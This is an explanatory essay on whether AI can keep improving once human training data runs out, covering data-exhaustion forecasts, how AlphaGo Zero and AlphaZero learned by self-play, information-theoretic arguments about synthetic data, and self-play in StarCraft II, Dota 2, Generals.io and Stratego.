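# AlphaZero and learning without human data: how far the result carries beyond games

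## Whether AI can keep improving without more human data

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are game-playing programs that DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, introduced in 2017. Both started from the rules of a game, with no human games to study, and came to play better than any person, AlphaGo Zero at Go and AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). They matter outside board games because most of today's AI, including the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts by learning from human data, meaning records of what people have written, played, demonstrated or judged. Developers are using up the supply of good public text, an important kind of human data, and researchers disagree about how far that will slow AI down. Some point to AlphaZero as proof that a shortage of human data need not slow AI down, while others reply that board games are a special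 case.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a very large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of its development, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of one, averaging about 0.8 of an English word. The training program compares the prediction with the token the writer used, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After "she put the kettle on to", for example, "boil" should become much more probable than "sing". Over trillions of these adjustments, the model learns grammar, facts and much of how people argue and calculate, because all of these help it predict the next token.

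Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then tune to follow instructions and solve problems, partly with more human examples and partly by trial and error. These later stages have started to use as much computation as pretraining, or more, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level.

Bigger models need more text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximation that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, known as compute. Under a widely used rule from 2022, the best results for a fixed amount of compute come from about 20 tokens per parameter. Together, these imply that the text required grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten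 times as much text. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, finds that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. By that rule, the text required would more than double each year, while the amount people write grows far more slowly.

### When the text runs out

Data exhaustion is the point at which developers have used nearly all useful human-written text. Epoch's researchers made the best-known forecasts of when this will happen and have revised the date more than once. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected in *Will we run out of ML data?* that high-quality language data would run out before 2026 and low-quality data between 2030 and 2050.

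Two years later, the same team raised its estimate of the supply. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Two findings from other researchers led to the change. Carefully filtered web pages were at least as good for training as books and scientific papers, which increased the stock of high-quality text fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied the stock by a further two to five. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 result that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the gains from more compute shrink quickly.

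The central date in the 2024 forecast is 2028, when the team expected training runs to reach 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Under the 20-token rule, a run of that size needs roughly 400 trillion tokens, about the whole stock. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used a hundredth as much compute. The date comes sooner if developers "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than the rule prescribes so that it takes less compute to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that with fivefold overtraining, the stock would be in full use by 2027. Meta had already overtrained Llama 3-70B tenfold.

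In its more recent revision, *AI in 2030* (September 2025), Epoch AI considers it plausible that developers will exhaust general public text before 2027, but does not expect them to run short of data altogether by 2030. Images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more if training on them improves the abilities that matter, which is uncertain. The other new source is synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves.

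These dates are not very sensitive to the size of the stock, because training datasets have been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that pace, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date of exhaustion by little more than two years, and doubling the supply delays it by about eight months. The same arithmetic applies to techniques for getting more out of each token. Xu and colleagues hid random parts of the input during training, which makes a model less likely to memorise repeated text. They estimated the benefit as equal to having 1.3 times as much text, or about three months of growth. Their models were small, and the figure may not hold at full scale. They also found that limited text hurts larger models more, so the largest developers have the most to lose.

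Progress would continue for a while after developers ran out of new human data. They could keep training larger models on the same dataset, and Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could yield the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before the gains level off. Villalobos and colleagues thought progress beyond 2030 would need new methods, and expected developers to find them because so much money would go into the search.

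The obvious new method is to let models write their own training text. Volume is no obstacle, since OpenAI's models were producing around 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's report. Maintaining quality is harder. Genewein and colleagues point to evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse, so a system that makes its own data needs some way to tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

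### Learning from attempts instead of examples

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. A dog that gets a biscuit whenever it sits on command learns in much the same way. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, also compares reinforcement learning to conditioning in psychology. Nobody has to show the learner the right action, but someone has to decide what to reward.

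The outcome signal is the score a learner receives for how an attempt ended. In football, it is the final result, which shows who won but not which of several hundred passes deserved the credit. A learning system has to work that out over many matches.

A system needs a simulator to make playing many matches practical. A simulator is a program that computes what follows from an action, so the system can practice without acting in the real world. Airline pilots use simulators to rehearse engine failures, which they could not do safely with passengers aboard. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the dispute over training data, likens the practice environments that AI companies now build to video games, in which a model can make potentially billions of attempts and learn from the points it scores.

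A learner also needs practice at the right level of difficulty. In self-play, a system generates its own experience by playing against, or setting tasks for, copies of itself. Like someone who practises chess alone by turning the board round after every move, it always has an evenly matched opponent that improves at the same rate.

When a task has no winner but does have a right answer, the outcome signal can come from a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. This is useful because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to fill in but only a minute to check. Much of mathematics and programming is also easier to check than to solve, and there the verifier is a proof checker or a set of software tests. A model can attempt many problems, keep only the solutions that pass, and train on those.

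Where no such check exists, developers use a proxy reward instead, a score that stands in for what they want. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish will get short calls, and perhaps many customers who have to ring again. Reinforcement learning strongly optimises for whatever score it is given, so a gap between the score and the aim tends to widen as training goes on.

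### The objection and the answer from AlphaZero

The case for expecting a slowdown is that language models owe most of their abilities to human records, developers have nearly used up the best of these, and people will not write new ones fast enough to keep pace with compute. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the 2024 forecast, compared the situation in Fortune (2024) to a gold rush that depletes a finite resource, and said that the field might struggle to keep up its pace once the reserves were gone. If that is right, it also affects the prospect of an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability driven by AI doing AI research. If the AI systems doing this research could learn only from what people had already recorded, they would face the same shortage as human researchers, and rapid self-improvement would stall.

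DeepMind's Go program is the standard counterexample to the claim that AI needs more human data to improve. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described a system that began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis wrote that the method was more powerful than its predecessors because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". More compute gave the system more games to learn from, and the games got better as it did.

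Genewein and colleagues think language models could overcome the shortage of text if developers used extra compute to search for better answers than a model gives at first, then trained the next model on the results. They call this "somewhat akin" to AlphaZero, and on balance they think the shortage may slow progress but isn't a fundamental barrier. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo Zero, left DeepMind and founded a company with a bolder aim, to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn reported that the company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion.

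Sceptics answer that Go has two features that most human work lacks. A computer can work out exactly what the board will look like after any move, and a count at the end settles who has won. No program can compute what will follow from a change of business strategy, and people may still disagree years later about whether the change succeeded. The sceptics in Transformer's account doubt that building better simulators is an easy solution, because current models do not understand messy real settings well enough to generate realistic data about them, and will not understand them until they have such data. One of these sceptics, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, expects models to need enormous numbers of records of experts at work, in every field and skill.

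Scoring is at least as hard as simulation. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of feedback that is dense, quick to scale and reliable for general intelligence above the human level the "Evaluation Problem". They warn that self-improvement may stall or degenerate without such feedback.

In 2017, Silver and Hassabis were fairly modest about scope. They hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems", and their first example was protein folding. DeepMind later built AlphaFold, a very successful program for predicting protein structures, but Epoch AI notes that databases of experimentally measured structures were essential for training it. Those measurements record nature more than human opinion or skill, but self-play could not have produced them.

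### Three claims that need separating

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three different claims. The first is that human data is unnecessary from the start, so a system given only a task and a score can reach expert level and go beyond it. The second, weaker claim is that a system may first need to learn by imitating people but can then surpass them without more human data. The third is that compute can replace human data in every domain, including those with no exact simulator and no agreed way to score an attempt.

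DeepMind's AlphaGo had trained on thousands of human games before it beat Lee Sedol, so its win is evidence that learning from human games does not limit a Go program to human-level play. AlphaGo Zero then showed that a program can surpass human players at Go without any human games. Both results come from a single game, so neither is much evidence for a claim about every domain.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed want to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from people. This is close to AlphaZero's approach in doing without human data, but they think agents still need to learn from the real world. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they hold that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator.

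The worry about running out of data depends more on whether human data limits how good AI can become than on whether AI needs human data at all. Future models can still train on the same 300 trillion tokens of text, so only the supply of additional text runs out. A developer who already has a good base model therefore has to show that the model can keep improving, and on more than the few tasks that are easy to score. AlphaGo Zero is best known for starting from scratch, which is more than this argument requires. It learned only one game, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a model could improve across a broad range of tasks.

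Even the optimistic forecasts are conditional. Genewein and colleagues say that simulated data can grow with compute in any domain where good enough simulators exist or AI can help build them. Epoch AI says that data may never become a bottleneck if synthetic data proves general enough. These conditions have to be checked one domain at a time. The following cases test these claims in board games, driving, mathematics, open-ended writing and AI research itself. Each case raises the same questions about what human data the system used, whether it surpassed the people it learned from, and where its score came from.

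## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning from the rules of a game

Self-play is much older than AlphaGo Zero. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that played both sides of every game and learned from the results. It used a neural network, a function made of many simple connected units, to estimate from a position how the game would end. After each move, the program adjusted the network's parameters, also called weights, to bring its earlier estimates closer to its newest one. At the end of the game, it used the actual result instead of a new estimate. Over many games, accurate estimates spread backwards from the final positions, which are easy to judge, towards the opening.

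The weights started out random, so the first games were very long. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reported that they often lasted several hundred or even several thousand moves, where people need 50 or 60. But the games did end, and the network learned from each result. After 200,000 games, a network that saw only the raw positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from records of expert games. To improve play further, Tesauro added human knowledge as hand-written features, which described aspects of a position that experts care about. With these and a shallow search, TD-Gammon finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion, over 40 games.

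Go was harder, and early self-play programs reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board, was first trained on human games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained one network on 30 million positions from an internet Go server until it predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time. They then improved it by self-play, and the improved version won more than 80% of its games against the original.

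AlphaGo's second network estimated who would win from a given position, and there were too few human games to train it well. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. Human games were still useful for training the network that suggested moves. In the full program, the version that imitated people worked better than the stronger self-play version, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

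### The learning loop

Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero did not learn from human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described a single network with two outputs, (p, v). For any position s, the list p gives a probability for every possible move, which serves as an initial estimate of which moves are worth considering. The number v estimates the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

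Before each move, the program improves on this first impression with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves. For every move a in a position s, the search stores the network's probability P(s,a), the number of visits so far N(s,a), and the average value Q(s,a) of the positions it has reached through that move. It then runs many simulations, each in three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, take the move with the highest Q + U on a copy of the board, and repeat until the search reaches a position it has not seen before.
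2. Run the network once on the new position to get its move probabilities and its value v.
3. Go back along the path, adding one to each visit count and averaging v into each Q. The sign of v alternates, because a good position for one player is equally bad for the other.

The bonus U decides how much attention a move gets before its results are in:

U(s,a) = k · P(s,a) · √(total visits to all moves in s) / (1 + N(s,a))

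Here k is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. A move with a high probability and few visits has a large U, which shrinks as the visits add up. Early on, the search mostly follows the network's move probabilities. Later, Q dominates, and the search concentrates on moves that have turned out well.

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It turned the visit counts into new move probabilities, π, and chose its move from them. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it chose in proportion to the visits to get a variety of positions. After that, it played the most visited move. It also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that it could try any legal move.

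When the game ended, the rules determined the winner. Each position in the game became a training example with two targets, the search probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network is from its targets:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

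The term (z − v)² is the squared error in predicting the winner. The term −π·log p is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. The last term, scaled by a small constant c, penalises large weights, which helps prevent memorisation.

The loop works because the search usually picks better moves than the network does alone. Training the network to match π gives its initial move probabilities some of the benefit of looking ahead, and the next search starts from those better probabilities. Training on the game's result z is just as important, because the search mostly averages the network's own estimates. Without real results, a mistaken estimate could reinforce itself indefinitely.

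### An example with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that every simulation returns a value of −0.1 through A, +0.3 through B and −0.4 through C. In a real search these values would vary as the search went deeper. Let k be 1, and let Q be 0 for a move the search has not tried.

The first simulation goes to A, which has the highest probability. For the second, A scores −0.1 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.2, while B scores 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.3, so the search tries B. The result is good, and B gets most of the later visits, though the search occasionally returns to A as A's bonus recovers. The search first tries C on the 17th simulation, when C's bonus reaches 0.1 × √16 = 0.40, just above B's total of 0.39. The result is poor, and C gets no more visits.

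| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 14 | 1 |

Dividing the final counts by 20 gives the new target, π = (0.25, 0.70, 0.05). The network had given A twice the probability of B, and training raises B's probability. The term −π·log p is about 1.09 with the old probabilities and would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the target exactly. If the network had estimated v = 0.1 for this position and the player went on to win, the value error would be (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, so training would also raise v.

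The program identified B as the better move without being told, because the network's estimates were more favourable for the later positions it led to. Those estimates were based on the results of earlier games.

### How much the human games had mattered

Silver and colleagues ran the training loop twice, each time from random weights. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won their match 100–0. It played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. The second run used a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

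The team also held a tournament and rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Human games in training | Hardware in the tournament | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
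| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | Not reported | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence about human data, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. When the team trained both designs on the same self-play games, a newer type of network from image recognition added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Together these gains come close to the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days.

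AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It also used hand-written features and fast random playouts, so its loss to AlphaGo Zero can't be attributed to the human games alone either.

The cleanest test compared AlphaGo Zero with an identical network that the team trained only to imitate human players. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of moves in professional games, against 49.0% for the network from the three-day run. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours and ended up far stronger. The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. According to the main text, it was the human-trained network, but the table of errors lists a lower error for the self-play network, 0.177 against 0.207.

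The test shows that imitating people and playing well are different goals, since one network can be better than another at imitation but worse at play. It does not show that starting from human games is harmful, because the imitating network never went on to self-play and its training games were mostly between amateurs.

AlphaGo Zero's progress partly resembled a human player's. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, like a beginner, and by 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence. It discovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it was slow to understand ladders, long sequences of forced captures that human players learn almost at once.

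### Chess and shogi

AlphaZero removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero's method that were specific to Go. A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to get eight training examples from each position. Chess lacks these symmetries, since pawns move only forwards, so AlphaZero did not use them. It also allowed for draws and kept almost all its settings the same across chess, shogi and Go. The learning method was general, but each game had a separate network trained from scratch, so nothing learned in chess carried over to shogi.

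*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported the main results. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that already played above human level.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
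| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Won 61% of games |

The training times were short because so many machines worked at once. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Chess took nine hours, or 45,000 chip-hours of game generation, so a single chip would have needed about five years to produce the games. An earlier account of the project put the number of chess games at 44 million.

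*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero played Stockfish at chess with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, which led to a dispute over whether the match had been fair. Both programs had one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its ability to budget time, and Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. For the 2018 match, the team gave each side three hours plus 15 seconds per move and ran Stockfish on hardware like that of the computer chess championship. AlphaZero also comfortably won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings.

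If a draw counts as half a point, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% in the first match to about 57% in the second. The original conditions may therefore have exaggerated its lead, although the two matches differed in several ways. The hardware was not strictly comparable in either match, because Stockfish could not use TPUs. These problems have little effect on the claim about human data, because a program roughly level with Stockfish would still have been far better than any person.

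AlphaZero also searched far fewer positions than Stockfish, about 60,000 a second against 60 million, and still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero's search benefits from averaging evaluations over many positions, because the neural network's occasional large errors then tend to cancel out. The usual chess search follows the best reply at every step, so one large error can decide the move.

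### What people still supplied

The program trained without human games, but people provided much else. It had the complete rules, including which moves were legal, the position each move led to and how to score a finished game. The network's input was arranged like the board, and the network's design came from image recognition. The engineers chose the number of simulations, the learning rates and the limit on game length. For AlphaGo Zero, they tuned the search settings automatically on a preliminary run, then again for the longer run.

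Silver and colleagues scored the training games with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a definite result for any final position. They chose these rules because the usual ways of counting a Go game assume that the players have settled every boundary, which beginners and random programs often fail to do.

These contributions are general knowledge about games and learning, not records of how anyone played, so they do not count as human data in the sense that matters for data exhaustion. But they show how much a developer needs to know about a task before self-play can begin. Go and chess had exact written rules long before anyone wanted to train a computer on them.

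### Where the new knowledge came from

AlphaZero ended up with a network of tens of millions of parameters and a better grasp of chess than any person, all without outside data. The knowledge was already implicit in the rules. In a game where both players see everything and chance plays no part, every position has a definite value under perfect play. At the end of the game, that value is the result. Earlier on, writing s′ for the position after a move, it is

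v*(s) = the largest value of −v*(s′) over all legal moves

A short program could use this formula to work backwards from every possible ending and play perfectly, but it would never finish. Silver and colleagues put a typical chess game at about 80 moves with 35 choices at each, or roughly 10¹²³ possible sequences. For Go, with about 150 moves and 250 choices, the number is around 10³⁶⁰. The rules determine perfect play, but computing it exactly is infeasible, so AlphaZero's training was a way to find a good approximation.

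There is a well-known objection to learning this way, based on information theory. The data processing inequality is a theorem about what happens when someone collects data X about a subject W and then computes something new, Y, from X alone. It states that

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing can lose information about the subject but cannot add any. Applied to language models, this seems to mean that text a model generates can teach nothing about the world that was not already in its training data. A related measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that can produce something. By that measure, AlphaZero's huge network contains very little, because the rules of chess and the training program are both short.

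Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this conclusion is absurd and comes from assuming unlimited computing power. Someone who could search every possible game of chess would learn nothing from AlphaZero, but for anyone with limited computing power, having the trained network is very different from having only the rules.

They propose a measure that takes this limit into account. Consider all the programs that can predict a dataset X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

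length of P + average number of bits needed to describe X with the help of P

The length of this best program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computing power can extract. The remaining bits are what still looks random to that learner. A page of random digits and a page of zeros both have almost no epiplexity, because no program can do better than guess the random digits and a tiny program predicts the zeros perfectly.

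The team demonstrated the idea with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. They trained language models to predict the state of a row after 48 steps. The models learned the patterns from one rule almost at once. They learned nothing from a second rule, whose patterns looked random. A third rule produced complex patterns, and the models kept improving as they trained. The three rules were equally short and took the same computation to run, so computation can create a lot of learnable structure but doesn't always.

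The argument about AlphaZero is an analogy, since Finzi and colleagues did not measure the epiplexity of its games. Their theorem that a fixed procedure can create information concerns random-looking information, which is no use for playing chess. They also prove that data with high epiplexity exists, but the proof guarantees only a very modest amount of epiplexity. The cellular automata and an experiment with human chess games are better evidence. A model that had to work out the moves from the final position extracted more structure than one that read the moves first, and it later became better at judging who was ahead. But it did no better on chess puzzles, and the researchers warn that more structure does not guarantee better results on a given task.

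Later work has begun to test the idea on models that generate their own training data. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) trains one model on problems written by another to estimate how much structure the problems contain. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports that data with higher epiplexity tends to help models more on unfamiliar kinds of data. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), models trained only on self-generated data became better at predicting natural data they had never seen. This is a step beyond board games because the training and test data had no rules in common. However, the models could have improved by learning general kinds of pattern, without learning any new facts about the world.

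The data processing inequality still holds in all these cases. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) explains that the inequality limits closed systems, in which a model reuses only the information it already contains. A verifier or an environment opens the system by adding a signal that depends on the subject being learned. Random exploration alone is not enough, because randomness carries no information about the subject.

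In Go, the rules provide such a signal after every game and fully determine what good play is, so the inequality sets no useful limit. It matters much more when the answer depends on facts the learner doesn't have. For example, computation on the rules of chess can't reveal which openings were fashionable in 1890, and thinking about existing medical papers, however long it continues, may not reveal whether an untested drug works. How far a language model could improve without new data depends partly on how much of what it needs to know follows from what it already has.

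### The five conditions

AlphaZero could rely on five features of its games, each with a specific role in the algorithm. The first is an exact, fast simulator, which the search uses at every step. At 1,600 simulations a move and about 150 moves a game, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run involved around a trillion simulations. At one second each in the real world, they would have taken more than 37,000 years. The simulator must also be accurate because the search looks for the move with the best predicted result, so if the simulator overrates a bad move, the search will tend to find and choose it. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, loosened this requirement by learning its own model of the game to use in the search.

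The rules also determined the outcome of each game. This outcome is the z in the loss, and it is the only part of the training target that does not come from the network's own estimates. A computer could score all 4.9 million games without mistakes and with almost no computation. Scores from a person or another model would have been only a proxy for the true outcome.

Self-play provided an opponent of equal strength. When one side nearly always wins, as when a beginner plays grandmasters, the results give little information about which moves were good. If a player wins a fraction w of games and the result z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the variance of z is 4w(1 − w). This is 1 when the players are equal and only 0.04 when one of them wins 99% of the time.

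The network's estimates were meaningless at first, so learning depended on random play reaching outcomes that could be scored. Two random Go players will eventually finish a game or hit the limit of 722 moves, and Tromp-Taylor scoring then determines a winner. In most tasks, random attempts are less likely to produce useful scores. For example, someone typing at random would almost never produce a working program, so a system that started that way would get the same score for every attempt and have nothing to learn from. A language model trained on human text starts well above random, so it can get useful scores much more easily, but only because it has already learned from human data.

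Finally, each game was a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The search can therefore use a single value for both players and change its sign. The zero-sum structure also makes a copy of the program a sensible opponent, because a strategy that does as well as possible against a perfect opponent is guaranteed to do at least that well against anyone else. When players can gain by cooperating, a program may learn behavior that works with its own copies but fails with people. Even in Go, the guarantee covers only perfect play, which AlphaZero approximates, and people have since found strange strategies that beat very strong Go programs trained in much the same way.

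## StarCraft II, Stratego and the strategies that defeat Go programs

In Go, chess and shogi, both players see the whole board, and a game rarely takes more than a few hundred moves. After AlphaZero, researchers applied self-play to games that take thousands of decisions or hide much of the position. These games can still be simulated exactly, and their rules still determine the winner. They are harder because a program playing at random seldom finds a good strategy, or because each player has to guess what the other is hiding.

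### Human games in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, with most of the map out of sight. A player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with about 250 in Go, and an early choice of building may decide the game ten minutes later. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) reached Grandmaster level, the top league, with all three of the game's races. It was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. DeepMind (2019) noted that AlphaStar played on the official server, with the same maps and conditions as its human opponents.

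AlphaStar first learned by imitating people, using about 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. DeepMind started this way because random play almost never wins at StarCraft, where a player has to gather minerals, build a barracks, train soldiers and find the enemy base. Self-play from scratch can also settle on a crude early attack, because its equally inexperienced opponents haven't learned to stop it.

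Human data also shaped the reinforcement learning that followed. AlphaStar received a penalty for straying far from the network that imitated people, and extra rewards for copying the order in which human players built their structures and units. This kept it practising strategies it might otherwise have dropped before it could play them well.

DeepMind changed the opponents too. A program that plays only against its latest version can go round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, it would learn to beat rock, then paper, then scissors, and end up where it started. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league, a growing collection of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. Each type of agent had its own opponents:

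- Main agents, which DeepMind wanted to make as strong as possible, played against themselves and against frozen copies from the whole league.
- Main exploiters played against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that worked against the league as a whole.

Main agents mostly practised against the old opponents that gave them the most trouble. If a main agent beat a frozen copy with probability w, that copy had a weight of (1 − w)² in the choice of the next opponent. A copy the agent beat half the time had a weight of 0.25, and one it beat 90% of the time had a weight of 0.01, so the agent met the harder opponent 25 times as often. An exploiter could be useful even if it was a poor all-round player, because a single surprise attack that worked forced the main agents to learn to stop it.

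DeepMind measured how much each part contributed by running ablations, smaller training runs that each left something out. Adding exploiters to the league made the main agents stronger and harder to beat. The agent trained without human data was by far the weakest in the comparison, which is good evidence that AlphaStar's method needed human games at the scale DeepMind used. It is much weaker evidence that learning StarCraft requires them, because a better method or far more practice might have made up for their absence.

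### More practice instead of human games

OpenAI Five is evidence that practice can make up for a lack of human games. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, in two straight games. It learned entirely from self-play. By OpenAI's count, it played for about 45,000 years' worth of game time in ten months by running many games at once. Someone who played eight hours a day for 20 years would accumulate less than seven years.

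People still gave OpenAI Five a lot of help. Learning only from the win or loss at the end of a 45-minute game would have been very slow, so researchers who knew the game designed a reward that also gave points along the way, for example for collecting gold, killing enemies and damaging buildings. Such points are a proxy reward, since a team can collect plenty of gold and still lose. Hand-written scripts handled some decisions, such as which items to buy, and the match used only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. This help came from human knowledge of Dota rather than records of human play, but it served much the same purpose as AlphaStar's replays, which was to get the program past the stage where it had nothing to learn from.

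Generals.io, a smaller game, allows a more direct comparison because one researcher has trained agents for it both with and without human data. Players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture the enemy general. The project page *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* explains that the first agent, built for a master's thesis, learned to imitate people before it began self-play. If it had started with random moves and little computing power, it would hardly ever have won, because random play on a full-size board almost never captures the general.

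Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, then trained an agent by self-play with a reward only for winning. After seven days on four graphics chips, it was better than any human player. It beat the two strongest 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. The speed of their simulator, which can run more than 40 million frames a second on one chip, probably helped a great deal. If one random game in 100,000 ends in a capture, a slow simulator may produce no useful outcomes in a day, while a fast one may produce thousands. Whether an agent needs human data at the start can therefore depend on how fast it can practise as well as on the game.

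### Stratego and the problem of hidden pieces

Stratego is a board game with far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a Flag, on a ten-by-ten board. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the weaker one leaves the board. Players usually win by capturing the enemy Flag.

Hidden pieces undermine AlphaZero's tree search because it begins by copying the current position, which a Stratego player doesn't know. Strong poker programs reason about all 1,326 hands an opponent can hold in Texas hold'em, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces. Gabriele Farina, one of the researchers who later built a successful Stratego program, told Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, that poker methods "definitely could not scale in this setting".

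Even the idea of a best move is more complicated in Stratego. A good chess move is good even if the opponent expects it, but a Stratego bluff, such as advancing a weak piece as if it were strong, works only if the player doesn't do it too often. Its value depends on how the player would have used a different piece in the same place, because the opponent judges the piece's likely identity from that. Strong players therefore have to choose partly at random, with the right probabilities.

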